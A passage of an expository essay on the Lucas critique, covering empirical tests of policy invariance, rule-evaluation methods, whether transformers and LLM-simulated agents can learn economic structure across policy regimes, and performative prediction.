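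Moll suggests that people forecast prices directly, and sets three conditions for any theory of how they do it. Economists must be able to compute the model, the theory must agree with evidence such as surveys, and people's beliefs must change when the economy does. The last condition comes from the Lucas critique. Moll doesn't claim to have the solution, but one candidate is a theory in which households keep re-estimating a simple equation for interest rates as new data come in. Their forecasts will adapt to a new policy, though perhaps slowly.

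### What the new models made possible

Even an imperfect DSGE model can distinguish between policies that the older equations treated as the same. Lucas's estimated consumption equation predicted the same first-year response to a permanent \$100 a year and to a single payment of \$100. A model that derives spending from what households expect to earn predicts different responses, and it will usually be right about which is larger even if its parameters are somewhat wrong.

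The new parameters also have meanings outside the model, so economists can check them against other evidence. If a model implies that firms reprice every eleven quarters, for example, economists can compare that with price records. They had no similar way to check the coefficient on last quarter's inflation in a wage equation. A parameter that drifts can also show what is missing from a model, as drift in the pricing parameter led Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez to firms' decisions about when to reprice.

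Chang and colleagues suggest that policymakers allow for possible shifts in the parameters. When the researchers did this for the wage tax cut, the 90% range for the rise in output widened from 3.0–3.2% to 1.5–4.5%, which includes the true figure of 3.4%. The range for hours widened to 2.3–3.8%, still well short of the true 6.1%. Some institutions hedge by using more than one model. Goutsmedt and colleagues found in 2015 that the French Treasury was running a DSGE model alongside one of the older kind that Lucas had criticised.

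## How large is the problem in practice?

Lucas's worked examples produce large errors, but they don't show how large the errors are in the equations economists use. If a new central bank rule changes behaviour only slightly, an adviser can keep using the old equations, which often fit the data better than models derived from tastes and technology.

### A test of whether behaviour follows policy

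In 1983 the econometricians Robert Engle, David Hendry and Jean-François Richard introduced a concept called super exogeneity, which economists have used to test the critique. In his thesis, the economist Jesper Lindé explains the test with two equations. In slightly simplified notation, they are

$$z_t = \phi z_{t-1} + v_t, \qquad x_t = b\,E_t(z_t + z_{t+1} + z_{t+2} + \dots) + e_t$$

Here $z$ is a policy variable such as money growth, measured from its average, and $\phi$ is the share of it that carries over to the next year. People choose $x$ by looking at all the policy they expect from now on, and $v$ and $e$ are random disturbances. Expected future policy adds up to $z_t/(1-\phi)$, so an economist who compares $x$ with $z$ will find

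$$x_t = \frac{b}{1-\phi}\,z_t + e_t$$

If $b = 0.2$ and $\phi = 0.5$, the coefficient on $z$ is 0.4. If the central bank changes its behaviour so that $\phi = 0.8$, the coefficient should rise to 1. If the economist finds that $\phi$ did rise to 0.8 but the coefficient stayed at 0.4, then $z$ is super exogenous for that coefficient, and the Lucas critique did not apply to this relation.

Other results are harder to interpret. If both numbers changed, something besides policy may have moved the second one, and if $\phi$ never changed, there was nothing to test. So the test can more easily provide evidence against the critique than for it. It also covers only changes that have already happened. For any other change, invariance "must remain a conjecture until refuted", as Engle, Hendry and Richard put it (quoted in Vansteenberghe, 2026, *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the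 Policy Rule*).

### Many citations and little evidence

Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, collected every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper. According to Goutsmedt and colleagues, Ericsson and Irons sorted the articles by whether they were theoretical or empirical, and by whether they discussed the critique in substance, mentioned it in passing or assumed it was valid. They found virtually no empirical evidence for the critique, while many studies had used super exogeneity to reject it for particular relations. Their own example was the British demand for money. This choice is surprising because Goodhart's law began with the failure of such an equation, although Goodhart's equation for M1 had kept working.

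*An empirical critique of the Lucas critique* (2000), a later review of the empirical literature, reached a similar conclusion. It found some studies that supported the critique, but no support remained after it discounted models with questionable specifications.

In *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, Lindé (2001) offered a different explanation: the test often fails to detect the problem. He built an artificial economy in which people look ahead, so the critique is true by construction. Its central bank follows money growth rules that he estimated for Federal Reserve chairmen Arthur Burns (1970–78), Paul Volcker (1979–87) and Alan Greenspan (from 1987). Halfway through each simulation the rule changes without warning. Lindé then fitted ordinary equations for money demand and consumption to the simulated data and applied the test.

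The table comes from the thesis version of the study and covers only the simulations in which the test detected the change of rule. It shows the share of these in which the test found no change in behaviour, a finding that is always wrong in this economy. The tests used the conventional 5% significance level.

| Change of rule | Money demand, 100 years of data | Money demand, 200 years | Consumption, 100 years | Consumption, 200 years |
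|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns to Volcker | 40% | 9% | 94% | 83% |
| Volcker to Greenspan | 37% | 20% | 24% | 14% |
| Burns to Greenspan | 0.1% | under 0.1% | 9% | 2% |

The test works well for the change from Burns to Greenspan, whose estimated rules were very different. About 12% of a year's unusual money growth carried over to the next year under Burns, compared with 24% under Volcker and 75% under Greenspan. An economist who detected the change from Burns's rule to Volcker's would usually still miss the change in the consumption equation. Real studies with yearly data rarely have even 100 observations.

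Lindé also reported that the simulated economy behaved very differently under the three rules. For example, inflation was about twice as variable under Greenspan's rule as under Burns's. But that comparison combines the direct effect of a new rule with the effect of changed behaviour, and the Lucas critique is only about the second. So Lindé's results show that the test is weak, but not how much behaviour changed.

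### Small shifts in the coefficients

*Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models* (Rudebusch, 2005) starts from an apparent contradiction between Lucas's argument and empirical tests. Estimates by the economist John Taylor suggest that the Federal Reserve raised its interest rate by 0.81 points for each point of inflation in 1960–79 and by 1.53 points in 1987–97. Lucas's argument implies that backward-looking equations, which predict output and inflation from past values alone, should have broken down after this change. Yet economists who tested such equations often found them stable.

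A change in the policy parameters $\lambda$ moves the behavioural parameters $\theta$ by roughly

$$\Delta\theta \approx \frac{d\theta}{d\lambda}\,\Delta\lambda$$

The problem is small if policy changes little or if behaviour is not very sensitive to policy. Rudebusch used estimates for the United States to calculate how much policy changes and how sensitive behaviour is to it. In one of his simple models, expectations have a weight of 50% in inflation, 30% in output and 90% in the interest rate that matters for spending. The model implies that 87% of an output gap carries over to the next period if the central bank responds weakly to inflation and output, and 79% if it responds about twice as strongly. In an economy where expectations matter much more than the evidence suggests, the same change in policy lowers the figure from 65% to 37%.

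In the 2002 working-paper version, Rudebusch also simulated 30 years of data under an early rule followed by 30 years under a later one, and repeated this 5,000 times for each combination of economy and rules. He then tested the backward-looking equations for a break at the known date of the rule change. With a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time, the median detection rate in the forward-looking economies was 6%, and the highest was 15.8%. The average coefficients hardly differed, so the breaks weren't just hidden by noise. To isolate the effect of changed behaviour, he ran the equations estimated under different past rules with the same current rule. They gave similar forecasts of how the economy responds to shocks.

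Rudebusch's design makes the problem look smaller in two ways. First, it leaves out constant terms, and with them any change in the central bank's inflation target, although Rudebusch acknowledged that such a change would produce an obvious Lucas effect. In Lucas's Phillips curve example, raising average inflation from 2% to 6% changes only the constant, which is enough to make the policy fail. Second, the remaining changes leave averages the same, and Hendry and Santos (2008) point out in *An Automatic Test of Super Exogeneity* that such changes are the hardest to detect.

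Rudebusch also had to alter the early rules. If a central bank raises its interest rate by only 0.81 points for each point of inflation, borrowing becomes cheaper in real terms as inflation rises, which encourages spending and raises inflation further. His method could not handle an economy like this, so he raised the response to 1.1.

### Why the studies disagree

Lindé and Rudebusch used different artificial economies. Rudebusch objected that Lindé's fits the real economy's movements poorly, and that rules for money growth are a doubtful description of Federal Reserve policy at the time. Lindé reported that money growth and interest rates rise together in his model but tend to move in opposite directions in American data. Rudebusch's model is probably the better guide to the size of the effect, but only for the kinds of change he allowed.

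Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, kept the weak early response to inflation that Rudebusch had removed. In their model, a central bank that responds too weakly lets expectations become partly self-fulfilling, so output and inflation vary more and inflation takes longer to settle. When the bank starts responding strongly, the coefficients of backward-looking equations change and the equations' typical errors shrink by more than half.

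The smaller errors interfere with the Chow test, the usual test of stability, which Rudebusch and Lindé both used. The test compares a single equation for the whole period with separate equations for the two halves, and measures the improvement in fit against the average size of the errors. Large errors in the early years can hide a real change in the coefficients, so Lubik and Surico corrected the test for the change in error size. The table shows how often they detected a change in behaviour in simulated data.

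| Interest rate response to a point of inflation | Inflation equation, usual test | Inflation equation, corrected | Output equation, usual test | Output equation, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.4 to 1.5 | 9% | 45% | 3% | 17% |
| From 0.4 to 1.5, with about twice as much data | 19% | 78% | 3% | 12% |
| From 1.5 to 2.5 | 10% | 23% | 6% | 16% |

They then tested American data from 1960 to 2005. The usual test showed no break in the equations for output and inflation, but the corrected test showed a break in both, and in the equation for the Federal Reserve's interest rate. They dated the breaks to 1983 for output, 1981 for inflation and 1980 for the interest rate.

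This is the best evidence among these studies that the critique mattered for the Volcker disinflation, since the equations changed when policy did. But the timing doesn't prove that policy caused the change, and a statistically clear break may be too small to ruin a forecast. The corrected test also failed to detect most of the simulated changes in the output equation, so finding stability there is still weak evidence that behaviour stayed the same.

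Nearly all of this work concerns monetary policy, so a finding of modest effects is weak evidence about policies that people are more likely to notice, such as an investment tax credit.

### When the replacement is less stable

Even if a backward-looking equation shifts with policy, the forward-looking equation that replaces it may shift more. In *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?*, Estrella and Fuhrer (1999) used American data from 1966 to 1997 to compare forward-looking equations for inflation and output, which other economists had derived from optimising behaviour, with equations that use only past values.

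To find out when policy had changed, they fitted a rule for the Federal Reserve's interest rate to data up to late 1979. The rule's typical error rose from 0.77 percentage points before that date to 1.85 afterwards. One of their two formal tests gave some support for a break in 1979 and the other gave none, but they assumed a break because the Federal Reserve is known to have changed its procedures that October.

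The backward-looking equations accounted for 81% of the variation in inflation and 90% of the variation in output. The forward-looking equations accounted for essentially none, though this measure is only a rough guide given how they were estimated. Estrella and Fuhrer concluded that some forward-looking models may be less stable than the backward-looking ones.

This doesn't contradict Lucas, but like the simulations by Chang and colleagues, it means economists can't assume a model is safe just because of how they derived it. Lubik and Surico's objection to the usual tests is a reason to be cautious about the apparent stability of the backward-looking equations, but it is no defense of the forward-looking equations, which fit badly.

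### Staying within the old regime

*Modest policy interventions* (Leeper and Zha, 2003) defines a modest intervention as one that does not significantly shift people's beliefs about the policy regime, and so does not cause the changes in behaviour that Lucas described. Economists can still use the old equations to analyse such an intervention.

Suppose a central bank's interest rate typically departs from its usual rule by 0.25 points a quarter, in a random direction. If the bank adds 0.25 points this quarter, nobody has reason to think the rule has changed. If it does so for eight quarters in a row, the departures total 2 points, whereas eight random ones would typically total about 0.7, and people will begin to suspect a new rule. In Lucas's notation, the bank is choosing $\eta_t$, the random part of policy, and has to keep its choices small and irregular enough to look random.

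This restriction still allows much of the advice that central banks need from one meeting to the next. It excludes larger questions, such as whether the bank should respond to inflation twice as strongly from now on.

A recent application shows how easily an adviser can go beyond the limit. Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, calculated how the Federal Reserve should have set interest rates over the eight quarters from the start of 2006 to stabilise output and inflation, using only data available at the end of 2005. One version assumes that the Federal Reserve surprises people every quarter while they keep expecting the old rule. The best path in this version was much tighter than the actual one and required large surprises for several quarters in a row. Kitagawa and Martinalli acknowledge that such repeated surprises make the assumption less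 credible.

### Building a new rule from measured surprises

In 2023 the economists Alisdair McKay and Christian Wolf showed how to evaluate a new rule without a complete model of behaviour. Their method is to measure the effects of several kinds of policy surprise, including announcements about future policy, and combine them so that interest rates follow the path the new rule would have produced.

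Suppose that oil prices rise, and that under the old rule inflation is 2 points above target this year and 1 point above next year. The old rule raises interest rates by half as much as inflation, so by 1 point and then 0.5. The government wants to know what would have happened if the bank had raised rates by 1.5 times the rise in inflation. From past surprises, economists have measured two effects:

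| Policy surprise | Effect on inflation this year | Effect on inflation next year |
|---|---|---|
| Rates 1 point higher this year only | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| Announcement now that rates will be 1 point higher next year only | −0.4 | −0.6 |

Adding 0.8 of the first surprise and 0.4 of the second brings the interest rate increases to 1.8 points this year and 0.9 next year. Inflation is $2 - 0.64 - 0.16 = 1.2$ points above target this year and $1 - 0.16 - 0.24 = 0.6$ points above it next year. In both years, rates have risen by 1.5 times the amount by which inflation exceeds its target, so these are the paths under the new rule. The economist did not have to estimate anyone's tastes or forecasting method. As in Marschak's tax example, the new policy combines changes that people have already responded to.

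The calculation accounts for expectations, because the announcement tells people this year what rates will be next year. But it assumes that people respond to the path of interest rates and not to the rule that produced it. It also assumes that a surprise twice as large has twice the effect, and that economists have measured enough different surprises to reproduce the whole path.

Lucas's Phillips curve example violates the first of these conditions. Its sellers pay less attention to price surprises when inflation is more variable, so a rule that changes the variability of inflation changes how they respond to any given path. Firms that reprice more often when inflation is high would violate the second condition if the new rule changed inflation a lot. McKay and Wolf's method therefore avoids the Lucas critique for a large class of models, but not all.

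The third condition is hard to meet. To reproduce an eight-quarter path exactly, an economist generally needs eight different surprises. Kitagawa and Martinalli had three surprises in the version of their study that uses announcements, so they could match the expected path only at certain dates.

### Choosing a policy with uncertain estimates

Kitagawa and Martinalli also examine what happens when a policymaker treats the estimated effects as if they were exact. Consider a central bank that wants to close an output gap of 2 points. Its best estimate is that each unit of stimulus raises output by 0.5 points, with a standard error of 0.25. If it ignores the error, it chooses 4 units. But a larger stimulus also multiplies the uncertainty about its effect. To minimise the expected squared gap, the bank chooses $a$ to minimise

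$$(2 - 0.5a)^2 + 0.25^2a^2$$

which gives $a = 3.2$. The expected loss falls from 1 to 0.8.

They compared the two approaches in simulations based on American monetary policy. The approach that allows for uncertainty did better in at least 95% of the cases. The approach that ignores it typically produced excess losses, measured above the best achievable level, almost eight times as large as the other's when policy worked through repeated surprises, and three times as large when it worked through announcements.

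In the 2006 application with announcements, allowing for uncertainty led to moderately higher rates followed by easing, much as it had with repeated surprises. The advice that treated the estimates as exact changed shape and even direction between the two versions. But allowing for uncertainty does not protect against the Lucas critique, because the estimated margin of error will be too small if people respond to the new rule in a way not seen after past surprises.

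### What an estimated slope can support

Vansteenberghe argues that economists have disagreed about the Phillips curve partly because they mean different things by an "identified" slope. They may mean that the estimate describes the past relation between inflation and output, that it comes from the measured effects of policy surprises, or that it is the only value consistent with the data if a particular model is true. None of these guarantees that the slope would stay the same if the central bank changed its rule.

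McLeay and Tenreyro's central bank hid the Phillips curve by responding to shocks, so an economist needs the bank's rule to recover the curve. Estimating the rule doesn't solve the problem, because part of it may not appear in the data. In the standard modern model of monetary policy, the bank controls inflation partly by threatening a strong response if inflation departs from its expected path. If the threat works, inflation never departs from it, and the data contain no example of the response. Vansteenberghe notes that data from another regime would not help, because the threat would be equally invisible there.

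Vansteenberghe concludes that the most credible studies often support a range of values, or only the direction of an effect, and that policymakers need decision rules designed for a range. Kitagawa and Martinalli describe one such rule, which is to choose the policy whose worst expected outcome across the range is least bad.

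## Can a neural network learn the structure from data?

A neural network is a function with many numbers that training adjusts to make the function's outputs match the data. It can represent much more complicated relations than the mostly linear equations Lucas criticised, so with enough data it might find the stable mechanisms by itself.

In *Simple Rules for a Complex World with Artificial Intelligence*, Fernández-Villaverde (2020) argued that a neural network mostly would not learn the structure from data, because machine learning is a flexible kind of reduced-form statistics. An airline can use past sales to estimate how travellers respond to the price of business class. But if it changes who gets free upgrades, passengers whose chances have improved will be less willing to pay, and the airline cannot tell from past sales how much less. He made a partial exception for data from experiments.

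### A transformer in a simulated economy

In *Can a Transformer “Learn” Economic Relationships?*, the economists Arpit Gupta and Alex Imas trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on data from a New Keynesian model (a DSGE model in which prices adjust slowly). They then simulated 50 periods with parameter settings that the network had not seen.

The network's predictions for the output gap, inflation and the interest rate nearly matched the true paths, though they fell slightly short at the extremes. Gupta and Imas also tested the network on single shocks to the economy, such as a surprise rise in firms' costs. It usually predicted the direction of the early response correctly and the size of the later response roughly. In between, its predictions oscillated too much and sometimes had the wrong sign.

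For comparison, Gupta and Imas fitted a linear system that predicts each variable from past values. Its mean squared error was about ten times the transformer's, and it usually greatly overstated the effects of shocks. They concluded that advances in AI weaken the Lucas critique in practice, at least for policy changes fairly close to those in the training data, but do not eliminate it.

After readers raised objections, they added a correction: the network had received the model's parameters and the shocks as inputs. Nobody has this information about a real economy, and it makes the comparison with the linear system uneven. Suppose output follows

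$$y_{t+1} = 0.8\,y_t + e_{t+1}$$

where the shock $e$ has a variance of 1. A forecaster who knows the equation exactly, but not the coming shock, has a mean squared error of 1. A forecaster who wrongly believes the coefficient is 0.6, but knows the shock in advance, has an error of only 0.11. So a tenfold advantage is weak evidence that the transformer had learned more about the economy.

Another problem, which the economics blog whymacro pointed out in *Learning the Macroeconomic Language*, is that Gupta and Imas drew the test parameters from the same distribution as the training parameters, so the network was filling gaps between cases it had seen. When Apoorva Lal repeated the exercise with parameters further outside that range, the predictions got worse.

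In a follow-up, Gupta and Imas trained a transformer on outcomes alone and compared it with a Kalman filter, a standard method that updates its estimate of hidden quantities as each observation arrives. The transformer had much smaller errors. This is a fairer test, but whymacro doubts it shows much, because the filter has only one series to learn from about how the economy works.

### Training on one regime or several

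Xu (2026), in *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, tested regime changes more directly. A world model predicts how an environment will develop after each possible action. Xu argues that a learner trained on data from only one policy rule cannot recover how the economy behaves under another.

A small example shows why. Let $x$ be inflation's distance from its target and $a$ the amount by which the central bank raises its interest rate:

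$$x_{t+1} = 0.9\,x_t - 0.5\,a_t + e_{t+1}$$

If the bank always responds to a gap $x$ by setting $a = 0.4x$, 70% of any gap in the data carries over to the next period. A network that learns this figure will forecast well. If the bank switches to $a = x$, only 40% carries over, but the network still predicts 70%. A learner that knew both coefficients in the formula for the next gap, $0.9x - 0.5a$, could put in the new rule and get the right answer. But if the bank never departed from its old rule, the old data cannot identify those coefficients, because 0.8 and 0.25 would fit equally well.

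When people look ahead, the two numbers are not enough, because the 0.9 may itself depend on what people expect the bank to do. Their decisions then have to be worked out again under the new rule. Xu says the only way to do this is to solve a structural model again. That is too strong in general, because McKay and Wolf's method can sometimes construct the effects of a new rule from measured policy surprises. But it is right for a learner whose data come from a single rule that the government always followed.

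Xu measured the problem in eight simulated economies. In each, several kinds of learner had to predict the next period's variables from the current ones and the coming shock. They trained on 5,000 periods under one rule and were then tested under another. Xu then retrained them on the same amount of data, drawn from several rules and a wider range of shocks.

The table shows the errors for six of the economies, measured in standard deviations of the variables under the original rule. Typical errors were between 0.004 and 0.08 while that rule stayed in place.

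| Change of rule | Transformer, trained on one rule | Transformer, several rules | Linear model, one rule | Linear model, several rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper entry for new firms | 15.1 | 0.30 | 18.9 | 0.03 |
| Stricter carbon policy | 6.9 | 0.31 | 6.7 | 0.11 |
| Higher unemployment benefit | 4.2 | 0.15 | 5.7 | 0.02 |
| Higher, more persistent government spending | 2.9 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
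| Stronger central bank response to inflation and output | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Central banks start responding to the exchange rate | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.07 |

The new rule moves the first four economies outside their previous range. Cheaper entry, for example, raises the number of firms by about 40%. The last two economies stay within their old range and the errors there are small, which fits Rudebusch's finding that changes in monetary policy rules barely shift the coefficients of simple equations. The largest errors therefore reflect both changed behaviour and ordinary extrapolation beyond the data, and Xu's design does not separate the two.

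The transformer's flexibility did not help it generalize from one regime to another. When trained under one rule, it did about as well as the linear model in most of these economies and much worse in the one with higher government spending. When trained under several rules, it was less accurate than the linear model in all six. Xu tuned the networks only modestly, so better-tuned ones might do better, but these results don't support the idea that a more powerful learner can overcome the Lucas critique without more varied data.

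The low errors after varied training also need a caveat, because the training data included the rule that Xu used in the test, as the paper acknowledges. The results show that a network can learn a regime it has seen. Xu left the harder test, with the tested regime withheld from training, for later work.

Someone also has to supply the varied data. Chib and Tan (2025), in a paper also called *Learning the Macroeconomic Language*, trained a transformer on real American data and millions of artificial histories generated by an estimated DSGE model. According to whymacro, the network correctly predicted that interest rates would stay near zero for a long time, but it also predicted severe deflation with high confidence just before the largest rise in inflation since the 1980s. A network trained this way can inherit the DSGE model's mistakes about how people respond to policy, and real data from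 the old regime may not correct them.

### What a capable agent must have learned

Two theorems from researchers at Google DeepMind show what an agent (a system that chooses actions) must have learned if it performs well in many situations.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes a single decision after being told how someone has intervened on its environment, for instance by fixing or shifting a variable. If the agent makes the best decision after every such intervention, including random mixtures of them, an outsider can use its decisions to reconstruct the causal model of everything that affects its success.

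They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have had a different treatment. To see how the reconstruction works, suppose the doctor must give an antidote to everyone on the ward or to nobody. Giving it is right if more than half the patients have been poisoned. A known share $q$ of them took a drug that causes poisoning with probability $p$, and the others are safe, so the share poisoned is $qp$. If the outsider sees the doctor start giving the antidote when $q$ passes 62.5%, they can work out that $p$ is $0.5/0.625 = 0.8$ without asking about the drug's effect. If the doctor makes small mistakes, the estimate is approximate. Switching at 65%, for example, would suggest 0.77.

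The theorem holds for almost all environments in which the best decision depends on how the environment behaves, but its other assumptions are strong. The agent has to do well under interventions on every relevant variable. Its decision must not affect the environment, which rules out a central bank setting interest rates, although Richens and Everitt expect they could relax this condition. The theorem also doesn't imply that training will produce such an agent. If the training data are compatible with several causal models, as in the earlier example of money and spending, the agent cannot learn which is right, however much it would gain from knowing.

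The second theorem lets the agent affect its environment and varies its goals instead. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, assume that the agent can pursue any goal made up of at most $n$ steps, and that its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. An outsider can then use its choices to estimate the probability $P$ that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state, with an error of at most

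$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P = 0.8$ and $\delta = 0.1$, this is 0.19 when $n = 11$ and 0.06 when $n = 101$. So an agent that can carry out longer plans must have a more accurate world model.

The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose an action succeeds with probability $P$. The outsider lets the agent aim either for more than $k$ successes in 100 attempts or for $k$ or fewer, and the agent's first move shows which it has chosen. If the agent switches from the first goal to the second when $k$ reaches about 80, then $P$ is about 0.8.

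This theorem assumes a finite number of states, all reachable from one another, and an agent that sees the current state in full and does not act at random. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extended the result to agents that randomise or see only part of the state, and reduced the number of goals they have to be good at. Richens and colleagues proved that agents that pursue only immediate results may need no world model.

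The assumption that matters most for the Lucas critique is that the environment's probabilities never change. An agent could reach many different goals in an economy where people always respond the same way, yet fail once they respond differently. Richens and colleagues note that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment. To plan in a fixed economy, an agent has to know how money and spending will develop after each action, but it doesn't need to know which of the two causes the other within a period.

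### How many regimes did the learner see?

These findings are compatible. Each regime in the data provides one point on $\theta(\lambda)$, Lucas's link from policy rules to behaviour. Gupta and Imas's first network was trained on many points, along with their parameters, and had to interpolate between them. Xu's networks failed badly when trained on one point and tested far from it, and did much better when trained on several points including the test point. Richens and Everitt assume success at every point and conclude that the agent must have learned the mechanism.

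A larger network or a longer history of the same policy regime does not add a data point on how behavior changes between regimes. Fernández-Villaverde counted only 292 quarters of reliable American data from 1947 to 2019, and he thought a complex network needs roughly ten million observations. Those quarters cover far fewer regimes, and other things changed along with policy. Other countries can supply more data points, though most of the eighteen that Lucas compared had the same kind of regime.

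Filling gaps between regimes can also fail if behaviour changes abruptly between them. In Lubik and Surico's model, behaviour changes abruptly when the central bank's response to inflation becomes too weak. A network trained only on stronger responses would have no data on that change.

### Language models as simulated citizens

*Economists are becoming scaling-pilled*, a post on the blog kawine, accepts that history contains too few changes of regime for a network trained on economic statistics, and proposes language models instead. People form expectations by reading the news and talking to each other, and economists and journalists have discussed every crisis at length. A language model that has read all this could reason about how people would respond to a proposed policy. This is a sensible way to get information about more regimes. However, much of the text consists of explanations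 written after the event, and these often conflict. Economists still disagree about the inflation of the 1970s, for example.

Several research groups have used language models to simulate the citizens. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulates up to 100 workers with Llama 3.1, a small language model from Meta. Each worker has an invented biography and an earning ability drawn from American census data, and chooses how many hours to work. Another copy of the language model acts as the government and proposes tax rates. The workers then have 128 rounds to adjust before the rates change again.

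The language model's tax rates, set for brackets like those in the United States, raised the simulated society's welfare by 93% compared with actual American rates. A search over nearby tax rates found ones that raised it by 114%. The researchers did not compare the simulated workers' responses with those of real people.

These workers change their behaviour when taxes change, which is an advance on the models Lucas criticised. But the researchers wrote the formula for each worker's satisfaction, and their instructions to the worker include whether its last change in hours raised or lowered that satisfaction. The simulation therefore resembles a DSGE model in which the language model searches for the best number of hours. In one version, the researchers also use the language model to judge whether each worker would be content with the tax rates, and they reduce the score of a discontented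 worker by a calibrated amount. If real people care less about their tax bracket than this penalty implies, the simulation will recommend the wrong taxes.

Karten and colleagues also let the workers vote each year on who sets the taxes, and claim that this mitigates the Lucas critique because the rules can evolve with the economy. Voting does not address Lucas's main concern, because frequent changes of government give simulated workers more policies to respond to but provide no evidence that real workers would respond in the same way.

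Studies of simulated survey answers give reason for caution. *Simulating Tenant Responses to Energy Policy Interventions with Transaction-Cost-Aware LLM Agent* (2026) cites a study by Bisbee and colleagues, who found that language models can match the average answers of real people. But the simulated answers varied too little and changed with the wording of the prompt, and the relations between variables differed from those in human surveys. *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* (2026) makes the related point that a panel of simulated people can pass rough checks on averages and still give imprecise estimates of how people respond to a change. The three monopolists, identical under every tax but not under a price ceiling, were an extreme case of this problem.

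An alternative is to train simulated households on records of real ones. *Economic World Model* (2026) uses repeated interviews from an American survey of household spending, which show how the same household's behaviour changes as conditions do. These interviews are a better basis for a simulated household than an invented biography, but they cover only the policies in force at the time. To study government borrowing, the paper compares its simulation with an older theoretical model. This comparison cannot show whether either is right about real households.

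A convincing test would compare the simulated response to a new policy with what people actually did. For a language model, the policy must also be newer than the training data. Otherwise the model may repeat published results, such as how much of their 2001 tax rebates American households spent. A few successes would support using the simulation for similar policies, much as Hurwicz's definition ties a structural parameter to a class of interventions.

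Users may not keep to that class. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025), a study of emergency planning at one institution, found that simulations were most useful where planners could check the simulated behaviour against something they knew. It also found that planners who came to trust the simulations in routine scenarios carried that trust over to new ones, which Lucas's argument gives them a reason not to do.

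## Can a predictive model stay accurate after people respond to it?

Lucas responded to changing behaviour by looking for parameters that policy does not change. Some machine-learning researchers instead accept that the data will change, and look for a model that is accurate afterwards. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) set out this approach in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also make its outcome less likely. If a navigation service predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers may fill it.

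In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting is impossible because people respond to forecasts. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that a public forecast can still come true. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, explain that such a forecast exists if the outcome is bounded and doesn't jump as the forecast changes. For example, if a candidate's vote share is 30% plus 0.4 times the share that a poll predicts, a prediction of 50% will be right. Rational expectations are a similar fixed point, in which people's forecasts match the economy those forecasts help produce.

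### Retraining until the data stop moving

Let $D(m)$ be the data that people generate once a model $m$ is in use, and let the loss $\ell(z;m)$ measure the model's error on one observation $z$. The model's performative risk is its average loss on the data it brings about:

$$PR(m) = E_{z\sim D(m)}\,\ell(z;m)$$

A model $m$ is stable if no other model would do better on the data that $m$ induces. It is optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is a model's risk on the data that it induces itself.

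The map $D$ resembles Lucas's $\theta(\lambda)$, with the deployed model in place of the policy rule. But a developer who only wants a stable model can often find one without knowing $D$, by repeatedly deploying a model and refitting it to the new data.

Suppose the model is a single number $m$, which predicts an outcome that averages $10 + \varepsilon m$. If the loss is the squared error, retraining replaces the prediction with the latest average:

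$$m_{t+1} = 10 + \varepsilon m_t$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, repeated retraining moves the prediction from 0 to 10, 15 and 17.5, and it approaches 20. Once the model predicts 20, outcomes average 20 and retraining changes nothing. With $\varepsilon = -1.2$, the predictions go from 0 to 10, −2, 12.4 and −4.88, and the swings keep growing. A stable prediction exists at about 4.55, but retraining moves the predictions away from it.

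Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable prediction by $\varepsilon$. Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version, in which retraining converges to a unique stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the most the data can move when the model's parameters move by one unit. The minimum curvature of the loss is $\gamma$, and $\beta$ is the most the slope of the loss can change when the data move by one unit. With squared error, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are equal, so the data must move by less than one unit, in either direction, when the parameters move by one unit.

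The condition is sufficient, but retraining sometimes works without it if the developer makes smaller changes. With $\varepsilon = -1.2$, moving the prediction only halfway to the latest average each time gives predictions of 5, 4.5 and 4.55.

Smaller changes do not help if no stable model exists. Suppose a school helps every student whose predicted chance of dropping out is at least 50%. The help always works, and students who don't get it always drop out. If the model predicts that everyone will drop out, everyone graduates. Retraining then makes it predict that everyone will graduate, and everyone drops out. No prediction is stable. A model that always predicts dropout would be wrong about every student, but they would all graduate.

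The theorem also assumes that the map $D$ never changes, so deploying the same model next year produces the same data. This assumption fails if borrowers gradually learn how to influence a credit score. The approach therefore still depends on people's response to each model staying fixed.

### Stable and optimal models

In the example with a single number, the stable prediction is also optimal if predictions change only the average outcome. The stable and optimal predictions can differ when predictions also change how widely outcomes vary.

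Suppose a website predicts how likely sports fans are to watch a video, and shows it more prominently when the predicted chance is higher. Before the website used a model, 70% of these fans watched. For each percentage point the prediction is above 50%, the share who watch rises by 0.2 points. The table applies a formula from Perdomo and colleagues to this case.

| Model | Predicted chance of watching | Share who watch | Average squared error |
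|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on data from before deployment | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The optimal model exaggerates how many fans will watch. It still has the smallest error, because the exaggeration makes more of them watch, and a group in which 77% do the same thing is easier to predict than one in which 75% do.

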